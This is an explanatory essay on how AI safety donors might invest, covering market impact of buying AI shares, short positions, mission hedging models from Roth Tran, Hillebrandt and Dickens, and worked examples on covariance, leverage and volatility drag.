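# Investing in AI companies for the sake of AI safety: market impact, short positions and mission hedging

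## How investing could affect AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their makers did not intend. Donors and foundations fund some of this work, and many also have savings or an endowment to invest. The companies that worry them are often the ones whose shares they expect to rise most if AI advances quickly. Some therefore buy AI shares and plan to give away the gains. Others refuse to own them, and a few bet that their price will fall.

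An investment can affect AI safety in two ways. It can change how much an AI company pays to raise money, and so how much AI the company builds or how much care it takes. It can also change the investor's wealth, and so how much they have to donate. The same investment can do both, and one effect can improve safety while the other harms it.

### Shares, bonds and bets on a falling price

A share is part ownership of a company. Its holder receives any dividends the company pays and usually has a vote on some of its affairs. A bond is a loan to the company, which owes interest and repayment on fixed dates, however well or badly the business does. *What Are Corporate Bonds?*, an investor guide from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, says companies use bond money for new equipment and research, but also to pay dividends and buy back their own shares.

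Young companies normally sell their shares privately in venture rounds. In each round, a company sells new shares at an agreed price to a small group of professional investors. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, raised $13 billion in one such round, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares to the general public, after which anyone with a brokerage account can trade them on an exchange. Many small investors hold an index fund, which buys all or a sample of the companies on a published list, such as the S&P 500, and roughly matches the list's return. Anyone with a broad American index fund already owns a good deal of the AI industry.

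An investor who expects a share price to fall can make a short sale, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later to return to the lender. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on short sales gives the example of an investor who borrows and sells a share at $60. If the price drops to $40, she buys it back and keeps $20, less costs. If the price rises to $80 instead, she loses $20. Her possible loss is unlimited, because there is no limit to how high a share price can rise. An investor can also buy a put option, which gives her the right to sell a share at a fixed price until a fixed date. The option gains value as the share price falls, and she can lose no more than she paid for it.

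Three terms related to risk also come up throughout this debate. Volatility is how far and how often a price swings. Correlation is how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (always in opposite directions) to +1 (always in step). Safety donors are interested in the correlation between the price of AI shares and the good that a dollar of safety money can do. Leverage means investing with borrowed money. Suppose an investor borrows $10,000, adds $10,000 of her own and spends it all on shares. Ignoring interest, she gains 40% on her own money if the shares rise by 20%, loses 40% if they fall by 20%, and has nothing left if they fall by half.

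### Where $10,000 goes

Suppose an investor buys $10,000 of shares in Nvidia, whose chips many AI developers use to train and run their models. If the seller is a pension fund, the fund gets the $10,000 and Nvidia receives nothing. The fund may then invest the money in another AI company, buy government bonds or pay it out to pensioners. Nearly all trading on stock exchanges is of this kind, with investors buying existing shares from each other in what is called the secondary market.

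Buying shares on an exchange sometimes gives money to the company rather than to another investor. Bloomberg's *Alphabet to Raise $80 Billion in Equity for AI Spending* (2026) describes a plan by Alphabet, Google's parent company, to sell $40 billion of new shares gradually on the open market. Someone who buys Alphabet shares on the exchange during such a programme could be paying Alphabet without noticing.

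Now suppose that she spends the $10,000 on new shares in a public offering. This is the primary market, where the company sells the shares and gets the cash, minus the fees of the banks that run the sale. Founders and early backers sometimes sell their own shares in the same offering, and they keep the proceeds from those shares, as the SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* on IPOs explains. The company's part is usually larger. In Anthropic's offering of November 2026, it was about $9,760 of every $10,000, based on the share counts in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026). But banks allocate most of the shares in an offering to large institutions and wealthy clients. An ordinary investor more often buys on the exchange a few hours or days later, when her money again goes to a previous owner.

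A stake in a start-up works like the offering if the start-up issues new shares for it. The company receives the $10,000 and can spend it on salaries or computing time. The sum may be noticeable to a firm with a handful of staff, though it would not be to Alphabet. If she buys the stake from an early employee instead, the employee gets the money. According to Asianet Newsable, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was reportedly in talks in August 2025 about such a sale by its current and former staff. Whether a private company receives the money therefore depends on who is selling the stake.

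### From a share price to the amount of AI built

Buying shares in the secondary market can still affect the company, because the price of existing shares sets the terms on which it can sell new ones. Those terms affect its cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors to raise money.

A hypothetical company has 100 million shares, and investors expect it to earn $500 million a year indefinitely, or $5 a share. At a price of $100, a buyer earns 5% a year. If demand pushes the share price to $125 while expected profits stay the same, a new buyer earns only 4%, and the company's cost of capital has fallen from 5% to 4%. To raise $1 billion for a data centre, the company must now issue 8 million new shares instead of 10 million, which leaves the existing owners with a larger part of the business. A data centre that would earn 4.5% a year is also worth building at the new share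 price, but was not at the old one. The 25% price rise was chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and no ordinary donor could cause one that large.

A high share price also helps a company that pays its staff partly in shares, as many technology companies do, or that buys a rival with its own shares instead of cash. Financing costs can also affect an AI developer through its suppliers. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that the company might get its computing power late, or get less of it, if outside financing became more expensive for some of its computing providers, which rely on it to buy chips and build capacity.

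A trade matters in this way only if it moves the price, the move lasts long enough for the company to raise money at the new price, and the company wants outside money. John Halstead, then head of applied research at Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give, made the last point about tobacco in a 2019 talk. He said that a large cigarette maker gets most of its money from selling cigarettes, so investors affect its finances only when it wants to sell more shares. The large AI companies rely partly on their own revenue and partly on outside money. Google's *Alphabet investor presentation* (2026) reports that Alphabet had $174 billion of cash from operations over twelve months, yet was raising about $85 billion from new shares and borrowing as well, to help pay for capital spending of $180–190 billion in 2026.

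Finally, the effect on safety depends on what the company does with cheaper capital. It might buy more chips and train larger models sooner. It might also hire more safety researchers, or feel able to hold back a model for another month of testing. A company short of money could build less, or it could cut its safety team first. A lower cost of capital therefore makes more activity likely, but that activity could be good or bad for safety.

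### Who would have supplied the money otherwise

An investor's counterfactual impact is the difference her investment makes compared with what would have happened without it. It depends on whether someone else would have supplied the money if she hadn't, so tracing her money to a company isn't enough to show what she changed. Impact investors, who hope to do good as well as earn a return, call this "additionality". Halstead complained that many of them ignore it and take credit for everything the company does.

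In the start-up example, if there was an 80% chance that another investor would have bought the same stake on the same terms, the $10,000 gave the company on average only $2,000 that it would not otherwise have had. In a popular offering, the chance of a replacement is even higher. Alphabet's bankers had more orders than shares for one part of the company's 2026 sale, according to Google, so if one buyer had dropped out, another would have bought her shares. Together, though, the orders raised the size of that part of the sale from a planned $30 billion to about $35 billion. A single buyer's counterfactual impact is her small contribution to an increase like that, or to a slightly higher offering price, and is much less than the sum she pays.

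Halstead thought an investor had a better chance of making a difference in venture deals, where few people know of the opportunity and a company may be close to running out of money, but he warned against assuming too much even there.

The same reasoning applies to the company itself. He argued that if Facebook had never won its market, another social network would have, so whether Facebook did good depends on whether that network would have been better or worse. If an AI developer fails to raise money, its customers may likewise go to a rival with much the same product. An investor's effect therefore depends both on whether the company would have found the money elsewhere and on whether another company would have done the same work.

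### Through the donor's own wealth

The other, simpler way a portfolio can affect safety is by changing how much money the investor has to give away. Here too, the comparison is with what she would otherwise have done. If $10,000 of AI shares becomes $18,000 while an index fund would have turned it into $13,000, choosing AI shares added $5,000 to her giving, not the full $8,000 gain. If the AI shares had instead fallen by half while the fund still rose to $13,000, the choice would have reduced her giving by $8,000.

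Both effects fit into one sum. Let W be the extra money that a purchase gives the donor to give away, compared with the portfolio she would otherwise hold, and let v be the good that one dollar of safety money does. Let C be the extra money that AI companies spend because of her purchase, after allowing for everyone who would have stepped in, and h the harm that each of those dollars does. The purchase does more good than harm if

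v × W > h × C.

Suppose W is $5,000 and C is $50. Buying AI shares is then a mistake only if a dollar of AI spending does more than 100 times as much harm as a dollar of safety money does good. If C is instead $5,000, buying is a mistake if the harm per dollar is greater than the good at all. h can also be negative for a donor who thinks the company makes AI safer than its competitors would.

The sum uses a fixed value for v, but v probably varies. A dollar may do far more good if dangerous AI is close than if progress has stalled. If so, when the money arrives matters as well as how much arrives. Mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value when the problem gets worse, is based on that possibility.

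### Five positions

People who accept all of this still come to different conclusions about what to own.

- Buy more AI shares than an ordinary investor would, and donate the gains, which should be largest if AI advances fast.
- Hold a diversified portfolio such as an index fund, with AI companies at whatever weight the market gives them, and donate from that.
- Own no AI companies, so as not to support or profit from work that may be dangerous.
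- Bet against AI companies with short sales or put options, either to push their prices down or to have money if the boom ends.
- Buy stakes that carry influence over AI developers, or fund new companies whose products make AI safer.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. People disagree about whether a donor's trades move share prices, and for how long. A donor who thinks they don't can hold Nvidia without worrying that she is speeding up AI, but she also can't expect to slow AI by selling or shorting the stock. People also disagree about whether companies build more when their shares rise or when they receive new capital. This matters most to anyone who gives money directly to a developer in exchange for influence, because C may then be most of the sum invested.

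People who favor buying extra AI shares and people who favor staying diversified can agree that trades don't affect prices, but disagree about whether AI shares will beat the market and whether the profits would come when money for safety work is more valuable. The answer depends partly on what other donors own. If much of the field's funding already comes from people whose wealth is in AI shares, another donor with the same holdings adds to the field's existing bet, while a short position would pay out if those shares fell and the other donors were poorer.

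Some of the disagreement would remain even if economists settled all these questions. A donor may think it wrong to profit from a company that endangers other people, regardless of how her purchase affects its share price. Two donors may also agree about how much a purchase helps an AI developer but disagree about whether the world is safer with that developer in the lead.

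## The case for holding AI shares as a hedge

Mission hedging works like insurance. For example, a foundation that fights smoking might buy tobacco shares. If tobacco companies get advertising laws weakened, their shares rise and the foundation has more money to fight back. If the companies go out of business, the foundation loses money it no longer needs. In the same way, a safety donor can hold AI shares because she expects them to pay best in the futures where a dollar spent on safety helps most. She doesn't have to think that the shares are underpriced or that AI companies do good.

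The economist Brigitte Roth Tran gave the tobacco example in *Mission insurance* (2019), an interview with the American Economic Association. She became interested in the question after newspapers reported that the Gates Foundation owned shares in Exxon and Shell. She named the strategy and built the first formal model of it in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2015), a working paper she revised at the Federal Reserve Board in 2017 and published in a journal in 2019.

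### A foundation with one enemy

Roth Tran imagines a foundation whose only aim is to reduce a harmful activity such as smoking. The foundation divides its endowment among various assets. Events then change the level of the activity to b₁ and the value of the endowment to a₁. The foundation spends all of a₁ on reducing the activity from b₁ to a final level, b₂. It chooses the portfolio with the highest expected utility, and its utility falls as b₂ rises. One of the assets is an "objectionable" firm, whose returns tend to be high when b₁ is high.

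The basic model assumes that buying the firm's shares doesn't change how much of the activity there is. It also assumes that an extra dollar spent fighting the activity does more good when there is more of it, and she gives two reasons why this might be true. The damage may accelerate, as when losing a species' last stretch of habitat does far more harm than losing the first. Or the effect of the foundation's work may grow with the size of the problem. An advertising campaign that persuades 1% of smokers to quit helps 10,000 people in a country with a million smokers and 20,000 in a country with two million, for the same cost.

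She then asks what happens if the foundation moves a little money from asset k to asset j. Write U_A for the extra utility from one more dollar and r for an asset's return, and set the endowment to 1. Expected utility changes by

cov(U_A, r_j − r_k) + E[U_A] × E[r_j − r_k].

E is the average over possible futures, and cov, the covariance, is positive when two quantities tend to be above their averages at the same time. Any investor cares about the difference in expected returns, E[r_j − r_k], but the covariance with U_A matters only to one whose money is more useful in some futures than in others.

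To find which shares have a useful covariance, she uses the capital asset pricing model, a standard theory in finance. It splits a share's return into a risk-free interest rate, a part that moves with the whole market, and a remainder specific to the firm, called idiosyncratic risk. Ordinary investors hold shares in many firms so that these remainders cancel out. The anti-smoking foundation wants the tobacco company's remainder, because a rise in smoking raises it even when the rest of the economy stays the same.

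If a foundation already holds the best portfolio on purely financial grounds, a small move towards tobacco shares costs it almost nothing, because small gains and losses balance at that point. The move also adds covariance, so the foundation should hold more of the firm than a pure profit-seeker would. Michael Dickens, who writes about investing for donors, points out in *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* that how much more is a separate question. If the firm's prospects are poor enough, the right amount could still be none. In 2015 Roth Tran wrote that such foundations "should" skew their investments towards firms they oppose, but by 2017 she wrote that they "may benefit" from it.

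Unlike tobacco companies, AI companies make up so much of the stock market that anyone with an index fund already has some of the hedge. A donor who has such a fund and buys AI shares gains only the hedging that the fund doesn't already provide.

### Six trade-offs

The full model includes factors that the basic one omits, such as donors who object to the investment. Six things can change when the foundation buys more of the firm.

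| Trade-off | What buying more of the firm does | Evidence or example |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Raises or lowers average profits | Some studies find higher returns on tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares |
| Market risk | Changes how much the endowment gains in booms and loses in slumps | A job-training charity needs money in slumps; a charity protecting open land may need it in booms |
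| Idiosyncratic risk | Brings in money when the firm's own business does well | Rising smoking rates lift tobacco shares |
| Fundraising | May put off the foundation's own donors | 64% of US private foundations took no donations in 2011 |
| Direct investment effects | May help the firm to do more harm | Probably small unless the holdings are very large |
| Direct disutility | Upsets trustees who dislike owning the firm | Differs from one institution to another |

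Foundations that keep a "firewall" between their investments and their charitable work consider only expected return and market risk. Foundations that divest also consider fundraising, direct effects and their own distaste, but they ignore how their need for money varies with the firm's success. Roth Tran thinks both groups will tend to own too little of the firms they oppose. She accepts that a foundation may still be right to divest if the firm's expected returns are poor or if the foundation's donors would otherwise leave.

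Other investors may also react to a large hedger. If they know that the anti-smoking foundation will spend its tobacco profits on cutting tobacco sales, they will pay less for the shares. The shares will then rise less when smoking increases, which weakens the hedge. A foundation that pays for carbon capture doesn't have this problem, because carbon capture doesn't reduce oil companies' sales. AI safety work includes both kinds. Research that makes models more reliable could help AI companies sell them, while a successful campaign to limit training would reduce their profits. Few safety donors are rich enough for Nvidia's investors to react to them. She also worries that staff whose salaries depend on the firm's shares might fight the firm less hard, which could happen at a small organization too.

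### From tobacco to AI

*A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'* (Hauke Hillebrandt, 2018) extended the idea beyond endowments. Hillebrandt thought people could hedge with their careers as well as their savings. Someone who worked at a leading AI developer could blow the whistle if the company was about to create something dangerous. The International Monetary Fund could hold technology shares, so that it would have more money for promoting employment if automation destroyed jobs. He suggested that AI safety donors might buy shares in large technology companies and give the profits to organizations that guard against AI risks.

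One of his conditions was that the market be efficient enough that the purchase makes no real difference to the company, which rules out seed money for a harmful start-up. Another was that the company shouldn't hedge too much itself. A meat company that invests in plant-based burgers is a weaker hedge for an animal charity, and by the same logic a technology company with large businesses outside AI is a weaker hedge for a safety donor. He also preferred companies that cause the problem to companies that only do well when it gets worse. When a reader questioned this, he agreed that correlation can be enough. The covariance formula doesn't depend on why the shares and the problem move together, although knowing the cause makes it easier to trust that they will continue to.

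Another reader asked why hedging would beat making as much money as possible, and gave a worked example about climate change. A foundation has $1 million to invest. Fossil fuel shares earn it $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, and both are equally likely. An ordinary portfolio earns $50,000 either way. Spending $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe. With fossil fuel shares, the foundation earns $15,000 less on average, but its profits buy an average of 3,050 healthy years, compared with 2,750 for the ordinary portfolio.

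The improvement is 11% only because the foundation gives away its profits and keeps the million. If it spent everything, the totals would be 58,050 with hedging and 57,750 without, so one year of hedging would improve the result by about 0.5%. The example also assumes that money is ten times as useful when warming is severe. If it were less than four times as useful, the ordinary portfolio would do better.

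He considered AI safety one of the most promising uses of the strategy. A hedger gives up some freedom to change causes, but he thought this would be less of a drawback for safety donors because many of them were already quite certain that AI was among the most pressing problems. He expected the hedge to work best in a "slow takeoff", where AI becomes powerful gradually. Donors would then presumably have time to sell their shares and spend the money.

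Several readers had doubts about the AI case. One wrote that safety advocates mostly weren't trying to slow AI down and often thought progress might help, so a hedge against progress would be counterproductive. He replied that he knew safety researchers who would slow AI down if they could. He also said that an AI company's share price reflects its chance of beating competitors to better AI, rather than when better AI will come. The second reply isn't convincing, because he advised holding many AI companies instead of one. In a broad basket, the winner's gains and the losers' losses largely cancel out, which leaves mostly a bet on how profitable AI as a whole becomes, and how soon. A better reply is that a donor can hedge against fast progress without opposing AI, as long as fast progress makes her money more useful.

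The same reader suggested that a scandal could lower the price of AI shares just as it revealed how dangerous AI was. The reply was that a donor who owned shares in many companies wouldn't lose much from one company's scandal, and that deaths involving self-driving cars hadn't shaken investors' confidence in the technology. But an accident that led governments to restrict the whole industry would lower the value of all the donor's AI shares, at a time when AI safety work might badly need funding.

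Two readers also doubted that an extra dollar does more good as a harmful industry grows. The problem may get bigger but also harder to solve, or new funders may take the best opportunities. He agreed that the strategy "crucially depends" on this assumption, which he found intuitively plausible for work that scales with the number of people or animals affected. Whether the assumption holds for AI safety is still disputed.

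### When a hedge beats an ordinary fund

Let R be what a donor's portfolio pays out, and let v again be the good done by a dollar of safety money. Both now vary between futures. If she donates everything, she does v × R of good, and she wants the average of that, E[vR], to be as high as possible. Covariance is defined as

cov(v, R) = E[vR] − E[v]E[R],

and rearranging gives

E[vR] = E[v]E[R] + cov(v, R).

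So a portfolio can do more good in two ways: by paying more on average, or by paying more when money is worth more. Write R_A for the payout of a basket of AI shares and R_F for that of an ordinary fund. The basket does more good on average if

cov(v, R_A) − cov(v, R_F) > E[v] × (E[R_F] − E[R_A]).

The left side is the covariance gained by switching to AI shares. The right side is the expected return given up, multiplied by the average value of a safety dollar. In the climate example, the foundation gave up $15,000 of expected return at an average of 55 healthy years per $1,000, or 825 years. The covariance was worth 1,125 years, which left the foundation with an advantage of 300 years.

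If v is the same in every future, the covariance is zero and the donor should look for the highest expected return. The condition also doesn't depend on how bad each future is. Fast AI progress might make the world much more dangerous without making safety funding any more useful, in which case AI shares would not be a hedge.

The essay *When to diversify?* restates the covariance as a "mission-correlated return", which an investor can add to the ordinary return. It equals the correlation between the shares and v, multiplied by the volatility of each, with v measured relative to its average. The essay uses a correlation of 30% for AI shares. If AI shares have a volatility of 30% a year and v has a volatility of 20%, the hedge is worth 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.8% a year. According to the essay, a donor focused on AI risk could plausibly hold about 20% of her portfolio in AI shares for this reason,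 but its numbers are illustrative and not meant to be taken literally.

Estimates of the benefit differ mainly because people disagree about how much v varies. *Selecting investments based on covariance with the value of charities* (2017), which proposed much the same strategy a year before Hillebrandt's essay, estimates the benefit at generally less than one percentage point, enough only to break a tie between similar investments. It assumes that a 5% rise in the relevant market would make a donated dollar 2% more useful. A reader of Hillebrandt's essay instead assumed that money for AI safety would be ten times as useful if advanced AI came soon, and calculated a benefit of about two percentage points a year for an AI portfolio.

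### Fast and slow AI progress

Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. An ordinary fund turns $100 into $110 in both cases. A basket of AI shares turns it into $150 if progress is fast and $70 if it is slow, so it also returns $110 on average. A third portfolio returns $70 in the fast case and $150 in the slow one. A dollar spent on AI safety does 1 unit of good in the slow case. The last two columns give the average good done by each portfolio if a dollar does 2 units of good in the fast case, and if it does 0.5.

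| Portfolio | Pays if fast | Pays if slow | Good done, fast-case dollar worth 2 | Good done, fast-case dollar worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fund | 110 | 110 | 165 | 82.5 |
| AI basket | 150 | 70 | 185 | 72.5 |
| Opposite portfolio | 70 | 150 | 145 | 92.5 |

When a fast-case dollar is worth 2, the AI basket scores (150 × 2 + 70 × 1) ÷ 2 = 185 and the ordinary fund scores 165. Their average payouts are equal, so the covariance accounts for the whole difference of 20. The basket would still score higher if its payout were lower by up to about $13 in each case. If its payouts were $10 lower, at $140 and $60, it would score higher than the fund as long as a fast-case dollar was worth more than 1.67.

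A dollar could also do less good in the fast case than in the slow one, because it would come too late. Research projects take years, and a company racing to release a model may have no time to use their results. Hillebrandt saw a similar problem with climate change, where oil shares might keep rising after it was too late for money to help much. If a dollar in the fast case is worth 0.5, the AI basket's score drops to 72.5, below the ordinary fund's 82.5, and the opposite portfolio scores highest.

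Mission leverage is the opposite strategy of owning assets that gain value when the problem eases, because money does more good then. It makes the good future better and the bad future worse, whereas mission hedging narrows the gap between them. A donor could move towards mission leverage by holding a smaller proportion of AI shares than an index fund does.

Buying AI shares can also be mission leverage. *Selecting investments based on covariance with the value of charities* recommends American AI companies to safety donors partly because safety advocates have more influence in the United States than in China or Japan, and because a clear American lead would make it easier for developers to be cautious. On that view, American success is the better outcome and also the one in which safety money does more good. The essay also makes the ordinary mission hedging argument that faster progress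 leaves less time for safety research, which makes the research more valuable. Donors may therefore buy Nvidia shares whether or not they want the price to rise.

### What the example leaves out

The example favors putting everything into the AI basket, or even borrowing to buy more, because it treats every dollar in a given future as equally useful, however many the donor has. In practice, a large foundation funds the best projects first and then weaker ones. If the good it does rises with the logarithm of its spending, each doubling adds the same amount of good. If that amount is also twice as large in the fast case, the AI basket is as good as an ordinary fund that pays $116 in both cases, compared with $123 without diminishing returns. The best mix is then about 92% AI basket and 8% ordinary fund, which gives the foundation exactly twice as much money in the fast case as in the slow one.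 Diminishing returns matter less to a small donor, because her own giving hardly changes what the next dollar can do. *When to diversify?* concludes that the strategy is likely to matter most to people whose wealth is small compared with the problem.

The example also assumes that she gives to AI safety whatever happens. Suppose she would switch to malaria prevention after slow progress, where a dollar is worth 1.8 on the same scale. The ordinary fund now scores 209 and the AI basket 213, so the hedge gains her 4 instead of 20. Being free to switch lets her do more good with either investment, but it also gives her less reason to hedge. Hillebrandt advised donors without a fixed cause to invest purely for profit. Roth Tran thinks a foundation with several missions still has a reason to hedge, though probably a weaker one. She told the AEA that she was proposing "a specific strategy for specific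 foundations", and the strategy would be wrong for a university with a broad educational purpose.

AI shares also depend on things other than AI progress. Interest rates, lawsuits and price wars can halve their value even in a year when the technology advances quickly. Suppose luck of this kind is equally likely to add $30 to the AI basket's payout or take $30 from it, whether progress is fast or slow. If every dollar is equally useful, the basket's average score stays at 185. With diminishing returns, the foundation would now do as well with an ordinary fund paying $111, and almost all of the hedge's advantage is gone. A more diversified portfolio would avoid most of that luck, and Dickens estimates in *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* that adding to such a portfolio usually does more good than adding an AI hedge.

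## The case for an ordinary diversified portfolio

The simplest advice for a safety donor is to invest as well as she would for herself and then give the money away. She looks for the best risk-adjusted return, meaning the highest expected profit for the volatility she accepts, and normally gets it by spreading her money across many industries and countries.

Dickens made the fullest case for this view in two essays in 2022. The first covers how much of a portfolio should go into a hedge, and the second applies the answer to AI. In the first essay, the ideal portfolio for a group of like-minded donors takes between 5% and 20% of its risk from a hedge, but he argues that most donors can do more good by fixing the rest of their portfolio first.

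### Where the next dollar should go

Dickens's donor can hold three investments. The first is a "legacy" asset that she already owns and wants to own less of, such as a founder's shares in her own company. The second is the best diversified portfolio she could hold if she cared only about risk and return. The third is a hedge, which here means a basket of AI shares. She sells a little of the legacy asset and must decide which of the other two to buy.

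He asks about the next dollar because donors can't rearrange everything at once. Much of the money belonging to effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with what they give, was tied up in a few large holdings. He guessed that half of it was in legacy assets, half in diversified ones and almost none in a deliberate AI hedge. He also guessed that effective altruists would need at least ten years to reach their best portfolio.

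A hedge can belong in the ideal portfolio and still be the wrong thing to buy today. In the first essay, the hedge is a position that doesn't move with the wider market, such as owning one industry's shares and shorting the rest. The best proportion of wealth to put in it is

ρ × σ_b ÷ (γ × σ_h).

Here ρ is the correlation between the hedge and AI progress, σ_b is the volatility of AI progress, σ_h is the volatility of the hedge, and γ is the donor's risk aversion. With a correlation of 0.25, volatilities of 20% and 18%, and a risk aversion of 1.5, the donor should have 18.5% of her wealth in the hedge. But she should also have 165% in the diversified portfolio, which requires borrowing. If she has half her wealth in one company and no loans, she is much further from her target for the diversified portfolio than from her target for the hedge. Once she has reached both targets, the hedge raises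 her expected utility by only 0.01% to 0.3% over the range of inputs that Dickens tried.

### How much more useful money becomes

These results depend on a utility function, a formula for how good each combination of wealth and AI progress is. With a risk aversion of 2, Dickens's function amounts to

U = −b ÷ W,

where b is the amount of AI progress and W is the donors' wealth. Twice as much progress does twice as much harm, and twice as much wealth halves the harm. An extra dollar also does twice as much good when b doubles. Wealth can at most reduce the harm to zero, so there is a limit to what it can achieve.

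A dollar's usefulness therefore rises only in proportion to AI progress, and Dickens thinks this makes mission hedging much weaker than the hedging businesses do. A baker who spends $90 on wheat for every $100 of bread she sells loses nearly half her profit if the price of wheat rises 5%. But if AI progress is 5% greater than expected, a dollar spent on safety becomes only 5% more useful. The AI basket did well in the earlier example of fast and slow progress because a dollar was twice as useful in the fast case. A donor who thinks one surprising year could make her donations twice as useful will reject Dickens's function, and with it most of his case against hedging.

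He chooses a straight line because he compares research to drawing ideas from an urn, with the most promising ones first. If advanced AI comes soon, researchers get few draws and one more could matter a great deal, but if it comes late, someone else would probably have had the same idea anyway.

He also considered a function in which AI goes well only if researchers finish enough alignment work (making AI act as its makers intend) before AI arrives. Faster AI progress could then make a dollar less useful, because the work would fall short even with that dollar. That would favor mission leverage. He dropped this version because its results depend almost entirely on guesses about how much work is enough.

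A third version, "compound-until-AGI", assumes that donors' wealth grows until AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can, arrives. Each dollar then has some chance of solving the alignment problem, and that chance shrinks as spending rises. Dickens tried a forecast from Metaculus, a prediction website, with a median of 22 years to AGI, and a 2017 survey of AI researchers with a median of 45. He found that the next dollar should go into the hedge only under absurd inputs, such as a hedge with a volatility of 300%. He thought this version might be more accurate than the linear one, but he based his main results on the linear one, which was more favorable to hedging. He also admitted that he had more or less made up all these functions.

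### How well AI shares follow AI progress

The model also needs a figure for the volatility of AI progress, which nobody measures directly. Dickens used three substitutes:

- Revenue growth in 66 American industries between 1973 and 2013 had an average volatility of 17.6%, or 19.9% when he measured each industry against the market.
- Scores on AI benchmarks, from chess to image recognition, improved with a volatility of 15.4% between 1985 and 2019.
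- Metaculus forecasts, converted into a yearly rate of progress towards AGI, varied by 8.9% between forecasters and by 4.3% over time.

The revenue data are plentiful but have little to do with AI, and Dickens had only a few years of the more relevant forecasts.

He then looked for an investment that moves with AI progress. Between 2008 and 2021, the benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.17 with an index of semiconductor companies and 0.15 with the S&P 500, so a donor with an ordinary index fund already had nearly as good a hedge. Across all industries, the correlation between revenue and share returns was 0.21, but it fell to 0.04 when he subtracted the movement of the whole market. The lower figure is more relevant to a donor who already owns the market and wants to know what one industry's shares would add.

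A reader of Hillebrandt's essay had given one reason to expect correlations this low. Oil production can rise because demand has grown, which raises the price, or because new supply has arrived, which lowers it. Cheap and plentiful AI could similarly lower AI companies' profits.

Dickens thought a carefully chosen basket could do better than a semiconductor index, but he set 0.5 as an upper bound and suspected the true limit was nearer 0.4. He also considered paying a bank to create an "AI progress swap", a contract that would pay out when progress sped up. He expected the bank to charge so much for such an unusual product that the donor would lose money on average.

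### The thresholds

Dickens compared the hedge with two diversified portfolios. The first is the global market portfolio, which holds shares and bonds from around the world. Against it, the hedge is the better purchase in these cases:

| Volatility of AI progress | Correlation the hedge needs |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 15% | 0.3 |
| 10% | 0.5 |
| Below 10% | No plausible correlation is enough |

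In each of the first three rows, the two numbers multiply to about 5%. A semiconductor index with a correlation of 0.2 falls short even at the highest volatility, but a basket with a correlation of 0.4 succeeds if the benchmark figure of 15% is about right. The result therefore depends on whether a donor can find a hedge with about twice the correlation of a semiconductor index, the obvious choice.

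One of his figures, in an appendix, doesn't fit this pattern. Using a volatility of 51%, estimated from the growth in the size of AI models, he reports that the hedge requires a correlation of 0.4. More volatile progress should make a hedge more valuable, so the required correlation should be below 0.25.

Dickens also compared the hedge with a "factor portfolio", which holds shares that look cheap or have risen recently, bets a little against the market as a whole, and adds a fund that follows price trends. He expected it to earn 9% a year with a volatility of 13%, compared with 5% and 9% for the global market portfolio. The hedge does worse than the factor portfolio even under optimistic assumptions about volatility and correlation. But the factor portfolio is hardly an ordinary one. Expecting 9% from it requires believing that certain kinds of shares will keep beating the market, and Dickens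 accepted that many readers wouldn't believe this. The comparison with the global market portfolio is the relevant one for someone who just buys an index fund, and the result there is much closer.

He was 70% confident that AI safety donors shouldn't put their next dollar into a hedge. He was less confident, at 60%, that they shouldn't hold extra AI shares for any reason, because some donors may also expect those shares to beat the market. He thought there was a 20% chance that he had missed a critical consideration.

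### What borrowing does

The diversified portfolios win mainly because the donor can borrow to buy more of them. Dickens assumed that she would accept a volatility of 30%, about twice that of the world's stock markets, and could borrow at 2% a year. Starting with $100 of her own, she can reach that volatility with any of the three investments:

| Investment | Expected return | Volatility | Amount held | Amount borrowed | Return on her $100 |
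|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global market portfolio | 5% | 9% | $333 | $233 | 12% |
| Factor portfolio | 9% | 13% | $231 | $131 | 18% |
| AI shares | 7% | 25% | $120 | $20 | 8% |

The global market portfolio earns $16.67 on $333, and she pays $4.67 in interest, which leaves $12. AI shares are so volatile that she can add only $20 of them before she reaches her limit. Although their return is higher before borrowing, they end up four percentage points behind. If progress is faster than expected, the AI shares have to do at least four points better than usual to catch up.

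Without borrowing, the global market portfolio returns 5% and AI shares return 7%. A donor could also leave out the bonds and buy a global share fund, which Dickens expected to earn about as much as AI shares. Choosing AI shares as a hedge would then not lower her expected return, and he concluded that donors who really can't borrow should probably buy them. In his first essay he had advised most of them not to hedge, but the hedge there included a short position in the market and had an expected return of zero. A donor with a fixed sum to invest would have given up eight percentage points of return on every dollar she put into it.

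He doubted that many donors were in this position. An investor with an ordinary American brokerage account can hold up to twice her own money in shares, wealthier clients can borrow more, and some funds borrow on behalf of their investors. Even at the two-to-one limit, the global market portfolio would return 8% with a volatility of only 18%.

The leveraged global portfolio's advantage over AI shares depends on cheap loans. Dickens assumed an interest rate of 2% when one large broker was charging 1.83%. If the donor paid 3.9% and nothing else changed, the two investments would earn the same. Bonds also pay more when interest rates rise, which would offset part of the higher borrowing cost. The factor portfolio would stay ahead until the interest rate reached about 11%, because it needs less borrowing and starts with a higher expected return.

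Borrowing also makes crashes worse. Dickens calculated that a well-diversified portfolio with 30% volatility would have lost about 85% of its value in the Great Depression and 70% in the 2008 recession. American shares alone, with enough borrowing to reach the same volatility, would have lost 96% between 1929 and 1932. A donor whose grants pay people's salaries might reasonably refuse that risk, but the case against the hedge weakens as she borrows less.

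### Volatility drag

Another argument for diversification applies even to investors who don't borrow. If an investment is equally likely to rise or fall by 30% each year, its average return is zero, but a rise followed by a fall turns $100 into $91. With 15% swings, the $100 becomes $97.75. This loss is called volatility drag. It reduces the annual compound return by roughly half the square of the volatility, or 1.1 percentage points at a volatility of 15% and 4.5 points at 30%.

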